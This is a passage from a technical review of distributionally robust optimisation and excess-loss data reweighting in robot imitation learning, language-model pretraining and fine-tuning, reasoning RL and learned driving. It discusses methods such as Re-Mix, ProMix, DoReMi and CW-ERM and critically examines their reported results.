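Agarwal and Zhang (2022) show in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* that noise can also change which final model DRO selects. In their example, one data source always produces 0.1, and the other produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model must predict both with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting 0.3 gives losses of 0.04 and 0.29, while predicting 0.6 gives 0.25 and 0.26. DRO selects 0.6 because its worst loss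 is 0.03 lower, although its loss on the first source is 0.21 higher. Subtracting the best available loss on each source leaves a worst excess of 0.03 for predicting 0.3 and 0.21 for predicting 0.6, so minimizing the worst excess selects 0.3 instead.

Excess loss can also lead to a worse choice. In another of their examples, with one small constant set to 0.01, three models have losses of 0, 0.50 and 0.51 on one domain and 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4 on the other. The third model seems the sensible compromise, and DRO picks it. But its worst excess is 0.51, against 0.50 for the second model, so minimising the worst excess picks the second model, whose loss is 0.01 lower on the first domain but 0.5 higher on the second.

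### When the reference is itself poor

Agarwal and Zhang subtract the lowest loss that any available model can reach on a domain, which *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) describes as the domain's intrinsic difficulty. A reference model gives only a rough estimate of this lowest loss. In the two-domain example, the policy's excess loss on B, measured against the reference model, falls to zero once its loss reaches 0.50, even though 0.20 is achievable. After that, excess loss gives no more reason to add weight to B than to the noisy domain A.

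Rare domains are the most exposed to this problem, because the reference is trained in a way that gives them little weight. Suppose a rare domain has an achievable loss of 0.20, but the reference only reached 0.80. Once the policy's loss is also 0.80, its excess over the reference is zero, even though it could still improve. So the worse the reference performs on a domain relative to what is achievable, the less the robust stage protects that domain. Sima and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a reference that is reasonably competent on every domain.

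### How Re-Mix chooses its weights

In *ReMix*, Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2025) applied excess-loss group DRO to large robot datasets. Their four-stage method, Re-Mix, adapts DoReMi, which chooses data mixtures for language models.

1. Rescale each domain's actions to the same mean and spread, then divide each dimension of the action into bins. The policy predicts a probability for each bin.
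2. Train a reference model with every domain weighted by its size, and keep the latest version that has not overfitted any domain.
3. Train a second policy for the same number of steps with group DRO on the excess loss.
4. Average the domain weights over the whole of that run, and train the final policy with these averages as fixed weights.

The rescaling makes losses from different robots comparable. Hejna and colleagues tested its importance on Bridge V2, a collection of about 50,000 demonstrations on a small robot arm. They gave some of the demonstrations random actions, treated these as a separate noise domain, and ran group DRO on this domain and a normal one. When they scaled the normal domain's actions to lie between −1 and 1, the noise domain got a weight of 0.943. When they instead gave the normal actions the same mean and spread as the noise, the noise domain's weight fell to 0.158.

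Scaling clearly matters a lot, but it is less clear why scaling was enough. According to the paper, this test used the raw loss, and a domain that no policy can fit should still have a high raw loss when the scales match.

The bins address two weaknesses of squared error. First, a few extreme actions can dominate a domain's loss. Second, if demonstrators sometimes pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right, a policy trained on squared error predicts the middle, and its loss stays high. With bins, the policy can give both sides a high probability.

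Early stopping keeps the reference model's loss useful as a baseline. Robot datasets are small enough for a large network to memorise, and a reference model that has memorised everything has a loss near zero on every domain, so subtracting it leaves the raw loss almost unchanged.

Re-Mix discards the policy from the third stage because, as Hejna and colleagues note, training directly with robust optimisation often lowers overall performance. The final policies used on the robot are diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. They are trained with fixed weights rather than by DRO, and those weights don't change if a different domain is difficult for them.

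### Which domains gained weight?

Hejna and colleagues' main experiment used 11 datasets with about 350,000 demonstrations in total. Experts had set weights for these datasets by hand to train RT-X, an earlier family of robot policies. The table shows some of the datasets' shares.

| Dataset | Share by size | Expert weights | Re-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 42.5% |
| Kuka | 24.9% | 25.1% | 12.1% |
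| Bridge | 22.7% | 27.5% | 19.9% |
| Toto | 3.4% | 4.1% | 16.3% |
| UR5 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Jaco | 0.8% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Cable Routing | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.2% |

The experts generally increased the weights of the small datasets, presumably so that training would not ignore them. Re-Mix instead halved the weights of Cable Routing, the smallest, and Jaco, because their actions are easy to fit. It also halved the weight of Kuka, which a robot collected autonomously and whose actions may be of lower quality. Across all 11 datasets, the Re-Mix weights leave an effective sample size of about 63% of the data, so the reweighting is substantial but far from extreme.

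Toto gained the most weight by far. Hejna and colleagues suspect this is because its actions remain unusually distributed even after rescaling, which makes them harder to predict. They say that increasing the weight of such a dataset is not necessarily desirable. Excess loss removes only the difficulty that the reference model shares, so a dataset can still gain weight because its actions have an unusual distribution.

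Re-Mix protected rare scenes even less in Bridge V2, which the researchers divided into 32 domains by location. It cut the largest scene's share of the data from 18.7% to 9.6% and raised the shares of many medium-sized scenes. But it lowered the shares of four of the five rarest scenes, three of them to almost nothing. The rarest fell from 0.12% to 0.003%. A scene can lose weight because the policy already matches the reference model there, which is harmless only if the reference model performed well on that scene.

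In a simulated assembly task, Re-Mix gave more weight to better demonstrations. Each domain contained the demonstrations of one of six human operators with known skill levels, and Re-Mix raised the combined share of the two best operators from 23% to 43%. Policies trained on a quarter of the data, chosen with these weights, succeeded in 59 of 100 attempts, compared with 39 for the original proportions.

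### Re-Mix on real robots

The researchers tested the final policies on two robot arms of their own, a WidowX and a Franka, with ten attempts at each of six tasks. None of the policies worked on these set-ups without further data, so every training mixture also included a few demonstrations from the new robots, weighted at 5%. The table gives successes out of ten.

| Task | Weighted by size | Expert weights | Re-Mix |
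|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot to rack | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Fork to rack | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Unfamiliar cup | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Cube to plate | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Flip bowl | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| Pen in cup | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total of 60 | 25 | 29 | 48 |

Re-Mix succeeded in 80% of attempts, compared with 42% when datasets were weighted by size and 48% when experts chose the weights. The paper's headline gains of 38% and 32% are therefore percentage points, and the relative increases would be about 92% and 66%. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also treats them as percentage points. The abstract on the conference proceedings' website gives gains of "over 40%" and "over 20%", which don't match these results.

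The improvement on the worst tasks was larger still. The lowest score on any task was 1 out of 10 with size-based weights, 0 with expert weights and 6 with Re-Mix. This is encouraging, but Re-Mix optimised the highest excess loss on any of the 11 source datasets, not the lowest score on a test task. The researchers had no access to the robots behind those datasets, so they tested how well the mixture prepares a policy for a new set-up. Part of the gain on the bowl task may be luck, since Toto happens to contain similar pouring motions.

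A gap of 23 successes in 60 attempts is unlikely to be due to chance in the attempts alone. Variation between training runs is harder to rule out, because the paper describes no repeated runs. When the researchers kept only a quarter of the data, the policy with expert weights fell from 7 successes to 1 on the carrot task but rose from 4 to 9 on the bowl task, which suggests that this variation could be large.

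That experiment used the weights to decide which data to keep, and tested the policies on four of the six tasks. With all the data, the success rate was 82.5% for Re-Mix, 52.5% for expert weights and 37.5% for weights by size. With a quarter of the data, the figures were 80%, 32.5% and 37.5%. Re-Mix's success rate barely fell, and the rate for weights by size didn't change, though it was much lower to begin with. Re-Mix may have held up better than the expert weights partly because it kept only 12% of the Kuka data but 72% of the UR5 data, whereas the expert weights kept 24% and 30%.

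Re-Mix did no better than weighting by size on the full Bridge data. Each succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts across two tasks. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the policy could already fit every scene well, which would leave little for reweighting to improve. When they kept only a quarter of Bridge, Re-Mix succeeded in 90% of attempts on four tasks and weighting by size in 50%. Part of that gap must come from which demonstrations each method kept, since a policy can't learn from deleted data. *Physical AI* concludes that the benefit depends on how varied the datasets are and on the training budget. These results fit that conclusion, but two tasks are too few to show that Re-Mix has no benefit on full Bridge.

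Two further experiments each removed part of the method and tested the result with ten attempts at each of three tasks. Using continuous actions to find the Bridge weights cut success from 87% to 10%, so the action bins seem essential. Training the reference model for another 50,000 steps after it had begun to overfit cut success from 73% to 50%. This evidence is weaker because nearly all of the drop came from the pen task, where successes fell from 7 to 1.

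### ProMix and the entropy penalty

Re-Mix has to train two extra policies, a reference and a proxy, before the final one, which takes a lot of compute if all three are large. Sima and colleagues therefore search for the dataset weights with a small reference and proxy, each with about 15 million trainable parameters. They then use these weights to train policies with 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

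Their data came from Open X-Embodiment, a large public collection that also contains the RT-X datasets. They used about 9,500 recorded runs in seven domains, from 368 runs of cup stacking to 4,786 of table wiping. Each training step draws 128 samples from every domain, so the loss estimate for cup stacking is about as precise as the one for table wiping. This avoids the small-batch problem for rare groups.

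ProMix also restrains the adversary. Let $\Delta_g$ be the excess loss on domain $g$. The adversary maximises

$$\sum_g q_g \Delta_g + \lambda H(q), \qquad H(q) = -\sum_g q_g \log q_g.$$

The entropy $H$ is highest when all $N$ domains have equal weight, and it equals $\log N$ minus the KL divergence from equal weights. So this is the KL penalty from earlier, applied to domains instead of single demonstrations, and $\lambda$ is the temperature. For fixed excess losses, the solution has the same exponential form:

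$$q_g = \frac{e^{\Delta_g/\lambda}}{\sum_h e^{\Delta_h/\lambda}}.$$

In the two-domain example, Sima and colleagues' temperature of 0.1 would give B 73% of the weight. With raw losses at the same temperature, the noisy domain A would get 95%.

The formula also guarantees every domain some weight. If $G$ is the gap between the largest and smallest excess loss, the numerator is at least $e^{\Delta_{\min}/\lambda}$ and the denominator is at most $N e^{\Delta_{\max}/\lambda}$, so

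$$q_g \ge \frac{1}{N}\,e^{-G/\lambda}.$$

With seven domains and a temperature of 0.1, a gap of 0.1 guarantees each domain at least 5.3% of the weight. A gap of 0.5 guarantees only 0.1%, which is little protection for a domain that training has begun to neglect.

Sima and colleagues report results on 15 held-out tasks, with 20 attempts per task and five training runs per method. The table gives success rates for policies with 50 million parameters.

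| Method | Average | Worst domain |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by size | 64.1% | 47.2% |
| Equal weight per domain | 68.4% | 51.4% |
| Expert weights | 70.3% | 54.6% |
| Re-Mix, reimplemented | 74.8% | 65.4% |
| ProMix | 76.2% | 68.5% |
| ProMix without the reference | 72.4% | 54.2% |
| ProMix without the entropy penalty | 73.8% | 48.7% |

Sima and colleagues use "uniform" to mean equal weight per domain, whereas Hejna and colleagues use it to mean weighting by size. Equal weights already favour small domains, so ProMix was compared with a stronger baseline. It raised average success over that baseline by 7.8 points and success in the worst domain by 17.1 points. Its average success was also 1.4 points higher than Re-Mix's, but Sima and colleagues consider that difference too small to show which method is better.

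Without the entropy penalty, the weights collapsed onto one domain within about 25,000 of the 100,000 training steps. The final weights had an entropy of 0.31, equivalent to equal weight on 1.4 domains, while those of the full method had an entropy of 1.24, equivalent to about 3.5 domains. Average success fell by 2.4 points, but success on the worst domain fell by almost 20 points, to below the result for equal weights. Reweighting by excess loss can therefore hurt the domain it is meant to help if the weights can concentrate too much.

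But the reimplemented Re-Mix, which also has no entropy penalty, reached 65.4% on its worst domain. Hejna and colleagues designed Re-Mix to average the weights over the whole run, including the early steps when the weights are still fairly even, whereas ProMix averages only the last 10,000 steps. That may explain why Re-Mix works without the penalty. The two methods also differ in the size of the model that searches for the weights, and the experiments don't separate the effects of these two differences.

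Removing the reference lowered the score on the worst domain by 14.3 points, leaving it slightly above equal weighting. This supports using excess loss, but a higher temperature might have recovered some of those points. Raw losses often differ more between domains than excess losses do, so the same temperature restrains the adversary less. The entropy of the weights fell to 0.82 in this version. Sima and colleagues trained it for 50% more steps but don't report retuning the temperature.

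### The two domains missing from the table

ProMix's main results list only five of the seven domains individually. The other two, table wiping and mug handling, together make up 65% of the data. Readers can calculate the combined result for these two because the averages cover all seven domains.

With equal weights, the seven success rates must add up to $7 \times 68.4 = 478.8$. The five listed rates add up to 317.8, which leaves 161.0 for the missing two, or 80.5% on average. The same calculation for ProMix gives $533.4 - 383.6 = 149.8$, or 74.9% on average. So the average rose from 63.6% to 76.7% for the five listed domains and fell by between 5 and 6 points for the missing two, which are the largest.

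Robust methods often involve this kind of trade-off, and many engineers would accept it, but the result is less simple than a general improvement. The worst domain also changed. With equal weights it was peg insertion, at 51.4%, which ProMix raised to 72.3%. With ProMix, the worst domain scored 68.5%. It must be one of the two missing domains, because all five listed domains scored higher.

The implied average for table wiping and mug handling falls from 80.5% with equal weighting to 74.7% with weighting by size. This drop is hard to explain, because table wiping's share of the training weight rises from 14% to 50% and mug handling's stays at about 15%. It might reflect interference between domains or an error in the reported averages.

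The scale of the testing in ProMix is another reason for caution. Its main comparison covers five methods, with five training runs each and 300 attempts per policy, which works out to 7,500 attempts on five types of robot. Re-Mix reports roughly 500 in total. ProMix describes neither the laboratories nor the physical set-ups. It is a new preprint, and its figures need independent confirmation before readers can rely on them much.

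### Do weights from a small model suit a large one?

ProMix's search takes 11 GPU-hours, 3 for the reference and 8 for the proxy. Sima and colleagues put a full-scale Re-Mix search at twice the compute of training the final policy, so the search takes 16 GPU-hours at 50 million parameters and 192 at 7 billion. ProMix saves only 5 GPU-hours at the smaller scale, where they ran the main comparison, although they describe its search as using an order of magnitude less compute.

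These figures exclude the temperature search. Sima and colleagues tried five values, and if each needed its own proxy run, the total would be $3 + 5 \times 8 = 43$ GPU-hours. That is more than Re-Mix at 50 million parameters but much less than 192. An engineer could also run Re-Mix at 50 million parameters and use those weights for the larger policy, since Hejna and colleagues designed them for reuse.

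The saving at 7 billion parameters depends on the weights remaining useful at that size. *Chameleon* (2025), a paper on mixing language-model data, cites several studies in which domain weights transferred between models of different sizes. For robots, Sima and colleagues found that ProMix weights beat equal weights at 15 million, 50 million and 7 billion parameters, with relative gains of 7.3% to 11.4%. The largest gain was at 50 million parameters, from 68.4% to 76.2%.

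The largest policy started from OpenVLA, a released model already trained on Open X-Embodiment data with dataset weights chosen by its developers. Its vision and language components stayed fixed, and only the decoder layers were trained. The result shows that the new dataset weights can help when adapting an existing large policy, but not that they would be right for training one from scratch.

There was also no search at 7 billion parameters for comparison, so nobody knows how much better weights from the large model itself would be. Domains that are hard for a small proxy may be easy for a larger network, in which case the proxy's weights would emphasise the wrong domains. At 50 million parameters, ProMix and the larger Re-Mix search gave similar results, which suggests that any loss from using the proxy is small at that size.

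### Rare cases inside a domain

A higher score on the worst domain does not show that the policy handles rare cases within that domain any better. Suppose one in 1,000 peg-insertion demonstrations shows a recovery from a jammed peg. Doubling the domain's weight doubles the influence of both that recovery and the 999 routine insertions. The recovery still makes up 0.1% of the domain's loss terms, and a policy can raise its score on peg insertion from 51% to 72% without freeing a jammed peg. Neither Re-Mix nor ProMix reports results for rare situations inside a domain.

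Smaller domains could let reweighting target such cases, and Hejna and colleagues note that a domain may be as small as a single recorded run. But the weights would then depend on losses from very few samples, and the reference model could memorise those samples more easily. Someone would also need to know which situations to separate.

*SCIZOR* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) filters individual pairs of situation and action. It deletes moments in which the robot makes too little progress towards its goal, and moments that nearly duplicate others. Deleting near-duplicates gives unusual moments a larger share of the remaining data, without using the policy's loss. In the paper's experiments, policies trained on the remaining data did better than policies trained with the baseline methods, which included Re-Mix.

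However, Zhang and colleagues tested their method on Open X-Embodiment data with only two simulated tasks and two training runs, and they chose their deletion thresholds partly by performance on the same data. Their score is also an average over attempts, so it is evidence that selecting individual moments can compete with reweighting whole datasets, but not that doing so helps a robot recover from a jammed peg.

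## Does the method carry over to language models?

Re-Mix took its method from language modelling, where researchers had already used group DRO to choose mixtures of text. A language model is an imitator too. The situation is the text so far, and the expert's action is the next token (a word or piece of a word) that the author wrote. If $x$ is a prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_L$ are the tokens of a recorded answer, the loss on the whole answer is

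$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Each term is the logarithmic loss of behaviour cloning in one situation. Pretraining minimises this loss on web pages, books and other text. Supervised fine-tuning minimises it on answers that people or other models wrote as examples to copy.

A language model differs from a robot in at least two ways. The effect of a token on the next situation is known exactly, because the program adds it to the text, while the effect of a robot's action depends on things like its motors and the floor. Pretraining text also comes from many authors rather than a single expert, and they continue the same opening in different ways. Even a perfect model therefore has a loss above zero, by an amount that depends on the kind of text.

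Researchers usually test language models open-loop, by measuring the loss on each next token of human-written text. They often report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 32 tokens. The model's own mistakes never enter the text during such a test, so a low perplexity on rare text doesn't show that the model can write a long passage of such text without drifting.

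### Robustness over topics

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) showed that extra common text can make a model worse on rare text. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on other Yelp reviews. When news made up 90% of the training sentences, the perplexity rose to 43. The number of Yelp sentences was still 500,000, so the rise must have come from competition with the news.

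Their remedy, topic CVaR, works as follows.

1. A program sorts the training sentences into ten topics by the words they contain.
2. For each topic, a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one provides a reference loss.
3. During training, the program keeps a running average of the excess loss on each topic.
4. The program gives the topics CVaR weights based on these averages.

Suppose the objective is CVaR of the worst 20%, and the two worst topics make up 10% and 30% of the data. Each topic then gets half of the total weight. In practice, Oren and colleagues found smaller fractions unstable, so they never went below 20%, and they gave every topic a weight of at least 0.1.

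On the mixture with 90% news, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on Yelp reviews by 5.5 points, undoing about half of the damage. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data.

Both the topics and the reference loss mattered. When the adversary could reweight individual sentences, perplexity rose above 80, because the worst sentences included garbled ones that resembled no real use. Without the reference loss, training concentrated on news, which is inherently harder to predict than reviews. The full method had higher losses than ordinary training on common news sentences. Oren and colleagues don't give an average over both kinds of text, so the size of this trade-off is unclear.

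### DoReMi

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, used group DRO only to choose the mixture of training data. They worked with The Pile, an 800-gigabyte public collection of text in 22 domains. As in Re-Mix, they first trained a reference model and a proxy, each with 280 million parameters. The reference model used the collection's default domain weights. The domain weights from the proxy's training were averaged to set the mixture for a final model with 8 billion parameters. The two small models took 8% as much compute as the large one.

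The highest average loss per token on any domain fell from 1.71 with the default weights to 1.46, a drop in perplexity from 5.5 to 4.3. The mean across domains fell from 1.64 to 1.40. On five tasks, mostly answering factual questions, average accuracy rose from 20.0% to 26.6%.

The worst domain therefore improved barely more than the average, and none of the 22 got worse. Even scientific papers from arXiv improved from 1.64 to 1.38, although their share of the training text fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable text needs few examples and very unpredictable text gains little from more, so more of the training can go to text in between, which also helps the model on other domains.

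Stanford CRFM's *DoReMi* (2023), a short article on the method, justifies the reference model by noting that every domain has a different irreducible loss. Yet with the default weights, the 8-billion-parameter model's loss was between 1.58 and 1.71 on all 22 domains, a surprisingly narrow range for text as different as source code and film subtitles. Independent replication of the per-domain results would be valuable.

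DoReMi was better for rare domains than Re-Mix was. The eight smallest domains all gained weight, and philosophy papers, the smallest, rose from 0.3% to 2.7%. But Pile-CC, a broad collection of web pages, gained by far the most, rising from 11% to 61%.

Xie and colleagues also tested the proxy itself, the only model in the procedure that group DRO trains directly. The table gives the loss on the worst domain when all models are the same size.

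| Parameters | Default weights | Trained by group DRO | Trained on the averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 million | 2.39 | 2.33 | 2.19 |
| 510 million | 2.14 | 2.23 | 2.14 |
| 760 million | 2.05 | 2.15 | 2.00 |
| 1 billion | 1.94 | 2.11 | 1.92 |

In DoReMi, the proxy model, which is trained by group DRO, did worse than ordinary training on all 22 domains at 510 million parameters and above. The averaged domain weights were still useful, though above 280 million parameters they helped the worst domain only slightly. Xie and colleagues suspect that the proxy does worse because its training multiplies losses by the weights, whereas the final model is trained on text sampled in proportion to them. Whatever the cause, DoReMi's success is evidence for training on a fixed mixture that DRO helped to find, not for training the final model with DRO.

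Excess loss was again essential. Using raw losses to find the weights for a 280-million-parameter model raised its worst-domain loss from 2.39 to 2.66.

### Are the weights stable?

The weights changed greatly with the size of the proxy. A proxy with 1 billion parameters gave Pile-CC 12% of the weight, compared with 61% from the smaller proxy. It gave 33% to OpenWebText2, another collection of web pages, and raised summaries of medical papers from 1% to 15%. Across all 22 domains, the total variation distance between the two mixtures is 0.57, so turning one into the other means moving more than half of the weight.

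Both mixtures still improved the 8-billion-parameter model on every domain. Its worst-domain loss was 1.63 with weights from a 70-million-parameter proxy, 1.56 with a 150-million one, 1.46 with a 280-million one and 1.58 with a 1-billion one. Several quite different mixtures can evidently beat The Pile's default weights, and a larger proxy doesn't necessarily find a better mixture.

Changing the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, could also change the weights. Suppose a new tokeniser splits source code into twice as many tokens. If the total excess loss on a file stays the same, the excess loss per token halves, and the adversary gives code less weight. Xie and colleagues note that a domain's share of the tokens depends on the tokeniser, but they used only one, so the size of the effect in practice is an open question.

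### How did DoReMi do in later comparisons?

In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of text sources and compared DoReMi's weights with equal weights. DoReMi lowered the average perplexity by 0.2 to 0.4 points in three combinations and raised it by 0.7, 5.3 and 6.9 points in the other three. The combinations where DoReMi did worse all mixed source code with general web text, and the rest contained neither.

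Chen and colleagues trace such failures to how each method predicts the effect of a mixture. If $p_j$ is the share of domain $j$ in the next stretch of training, the loss on domain $i$ changes roughly as

$$L_i^{\text{new}} = L_i - \sum_j A_{ij}\,p_j,$$

where $A_{ij}$ measures how much training on domain $j$ lowers the loss on domain $i$. DoReMi's update is equivalent to setting $A_{ij}$ to zero whenever $i$ and $j$ differ, so it ignores any benefit that one domain brings to another. That benefit is also Xie and colleagues' explanation for why DoReMi worked on The Pile, so the method may have found a helpful mixture there partly by luck.

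Chen and colleagues' own method, Aioli, estimates $A_{ij}$ during training by briefly trying different mixtures. It beat equal weights in all six combinations, by 0.27 perplexity points on average. But Aioli minimises the average loss over domains instead of the worst loss, and the comparison uses average perplexity, so the results don't show whether DoReMi protected the worst domain.

The choice of baseline may explain part of the difference from the original results, since The Pile's default weights may be easier to beat than equal ones. When Xie and colleagues compared DoReMi with equal weights on a second dataset, which had eight domains, the first round gave about the same accuracy as equal weights. DoReMi matched weights tuned on the test tasks only after a second round, which used a reference model trained on the first round's weights.

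Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, replaced the adversary with a regression. They trained 512 models, each with 1 million parameters, on random mixtures of The Pile, then fitted a regression to predict a mixture's loss on Pile-CC. They used the mixtures with the lowest predicted loss to train a model with 1 billion parameters. Its average score on 14 tests of language and reasoning was 47.3, compared with 46.8 for DoReMi's weights and 45.1 for human-chosen weights. The search took about a tenth of DoReMi's compute.

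Training on Pile-CC alone scored 46.8, the same as DoReMi. Much of DoReMi's gain on such tests may therefore come from giving most of the weight to broad web text, which a simple rule could also do. The comparison is slightly unfair to DoReMi, because Liu and colleagues reused its published weights after removing five domains for copyright reasons instead of rerunning the method.

RegMix also gives the best evidence that small models can help to choose mixtures for large ones. Most such methods rely on the assumption that the best mixtures for a small model are also among the best for a large one, according to the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026). In Liu and colleagues' test on 64 new mixtures, the ranking predicted from the tiny models correlated at 0.97 with the true ranking at 1 billion parameters. This supports ranking mixtures by their measured results,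 but not DoReMi's weights, which depend on the course of a single adversarial run.

*DOGE*, another rival method, is based on a different criticism, that DoReMi trains its proxy to match a reference model when the real goal is a low average loss on new text. DOGE aims at that goal directly, but it beat equal weights in only one of the six combinations in Chen and colleagues' comparison.

### Supervised fine-tuning

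Few studies seem to have tested DRO directly in supervised fine-tuning on written answers, so there is little evidence about its effect on the hardest prompts. The closest test may still be Sagawa and colleagues' MultiNLI experiment, in which group DRO clearly helped the worst group. But the expert's action there was a single label, whereas a written answer may have hundreds of tokens, and a different answer may be just as good.

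*RobustDebias* (2026) applies group DRO to language models that fill in hidden words, with groups such as sentences about gender and sentences about religion. Its aim is to reduce social bias, which is a different goal from copying answers to rare prompts more accurately.

Other recent work uses DRO after the imitation stage, when the model is trained on human preferences between answers. Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, guard against a change in the mix of prompts and report better results on unfamiliar tasks. Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, give more weight to difficult stretches within an answer. Their method scored 4.4 percentage points higher on a set of mathematics problems and 2.7 points higher on a programming test than the same method without DRO.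 These are overall scores, so they don't show whether performance on the hardest problems improved.

### Group DRO for reasoning

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applies group DRO to mathematics problems where the model has no recorded answers to copy. In ordinary training of this kind, the model writes four answers to each problem, and a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. Each answer's score is its reward minus the mean of the four rewards, divided by their standard deviation. If one of the four answers is right, it scores about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and the rest less likely.

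The researchers group problems by how often the model has recently found at least one correct answer in eight attempts, so a problem changes group as the model improves. Their first method, Prompt-GDRO, keeps a moving average $S_b$ of the loss in each group $b$ and multiplies the scores of that group's answers by $e^{\eta S_b}$, up to a cap. This is the usual exponential weight with temperature $1/\eta$.

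A second method, Rollout-GDRO, changes how many answers the model writes per problem without changing the weights, and keeps the overall average at four. According to the underlying theory, the number of answers should grow with the square root of the variance of the training step, so a group with four times the variance should get twice as many answers.

The table shows how often at least one of eight answers was correct, averaged over several benchmarks, for three sizes of the Qwen3 language model.

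| Parameters | Ordinary training | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

The paper's headline gains of about 10% are relative, equivalent to 5 to 7 percentage points in its table. These results come from each run's best checkpoint, which may inflate every method's scores. In a small separate study, which Panaganti and colleagues describe as a toy, Prompt-GDRO raised accuracy on the worst group of problems from 33.9% to 39.6%.

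These gains depend on the checker, which imitation doesn't have. If all four answers are wrong, their rewards are equal and their scores are all zero, so multiplying the scores by a large weight changes nothing. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, this happens in 96% of sets of four answers. In imitation, a demonstration that the policy copies very badly usually produces a large training step, and extra weight makes the step larger, even if the recorded answer is wrong.

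Rollout-GDRO has no direct equivalent in imitation learning either. A model can generate more answers to a hard problem on demand, but an expert has to write any additional demonstrations.

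## Does extra weight on hard cases make learned driving safer?

Researchers can let a learned policy drive a virtual car through a recorded scene in a simulator and count the collisions. This closed-loop evaluation makes driving the most direct source of evidence on rare, dangerous situations. However, most of the experiments use hand-set weights or select training data by a fixed score, so they test emphasising hard cases in general more than DRO specifically.

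### Repeating the scenes where a policy fails

Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CW-ERM*, use the simulator to choose the weights. Their method has three stages.

1. Train a policy by behaviour cloning, and stop early.
2. Let it drive in every training scene, and list the scenes where it fails, for example by hitting another car.
3. Repeat the listed scenes in the data by a fixed factor, from 10 to 50, and train a new policy.

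If 1% of the scenes are on the list, a factor of 50 raises their share of the training data to about a third.

This weighting resembles a single adversary step in DRO, but it doesn't solve a worst-case problem. An engineer chooses one factor for every listed scene, and the weights stay fixed even after the new policy has learned to handle those scenes. The method also selects scenes by their collisions but trains on their imitation loss, whereas in DRO the adversary maximizes the same loss that the policy minimizes.

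The researchers trained the policy on 180 hours of city driving and tested it on another 60. The table shows the number of test scenes with each kind of failure. Perturbation means disturbing the recorded states during training, so that the policy also learns from slightly wrong positions.

| Training | Front collision | Side collision | Rear collision | Over 4 m from the driver's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
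| Plain cloning | 67 | 97 | 114 | 75 |
| Cloning with perturbation | 14 | 55 | 34 | 35 |
| CW-ERM, front collisions repeated | 9 | 52 | 38 | 39 |
| CW-ERM, side collisions repeated | 11 | 47 | 31 | 35 |
| CW-ERM, path departures repeated | 10 | 50 | 40 | 28 |

Each kind of failure became less common when CW-ERM targeted it. But the counts are small, and the 95% intervals for 14 and 9 front collisions (8 to 24 and 5 to 17) overlap. Perturbation alone produced most of the reduction seen with the best weighted policy. Repeating front-collision scenes slightly raised the number of rear collisions and path departures, though these changes could also be due to chance. On validation data, side collisions fell until the factor reached about 50 and then began to rise.

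### Moments when the driver changes action

A scene may contain only one moment that matters. In a recording of a car waiting at a red light, the driver's action changes only when the light turns green. A policy that just repeats the last action makes a single error on this recording, but when it drives, the car never starts moving. This is called the copycat problem, which also keeps a car braking after one mistaken touch of the brake.

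Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, explain why minimizing average loss favors such a policy. Suppose the driver changes action in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of moments, and the copycat has a squared error of 1 in those moments and 0 elsewhere. Its average error is $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is lower than the error of a policy that responds to the lights but has an average error of 0.02. Giving the changes ten times the weight raises the copycat's average error to about 0.09, so the policy that responds to the lights now has the lower error, unless its errors are concentrated in the same moments.

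To find these moments, the researchers train a small network to predict each action from the previous actions alone. The weight at moment $t$ depends on the network's error $e_t$. It is either a high constant for the largest errors or proportional to $e^{\tau e_t}$, where $\tau$ controls the steepness. The exponential weights have the same form as those in DRO with a KL penalty, but the method isn't DRO because the weights depend on the small network's error, not the policy's, and so don't change as the policy learns.

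The method was tested in CARLA, a driving simulator, on a benchmark with dense traffic. The table gives the share of trips completed, with and without the car's speed as an input.

| Training | Speed given | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, current image only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
| Cloning, recent images | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Keyframe weights, recent images | 43.4% | 36.8% |
| DAgger, recent images | 35.2% | 28.3% |
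| Boosting, recent images | 3.0% | 10.0% |

When the policy was given its speed, keyframe weighting removed the harm from adding recent images but gave no clear gain over using the current image alone. The gain was much larger when the policy had to infer its speed from the images. Keyframe weighting also beat DAgger in that setting, although DAgger could use 120,000 extra expert labels.

When the policy received speed as an input, weighting greatly reduced its error at changes of action but slightly increased it elsewhere. Without speed as an input, weighting reduced the error in both cases. When the weights were too steep, the policy sometimes couldn't stay in its lane.

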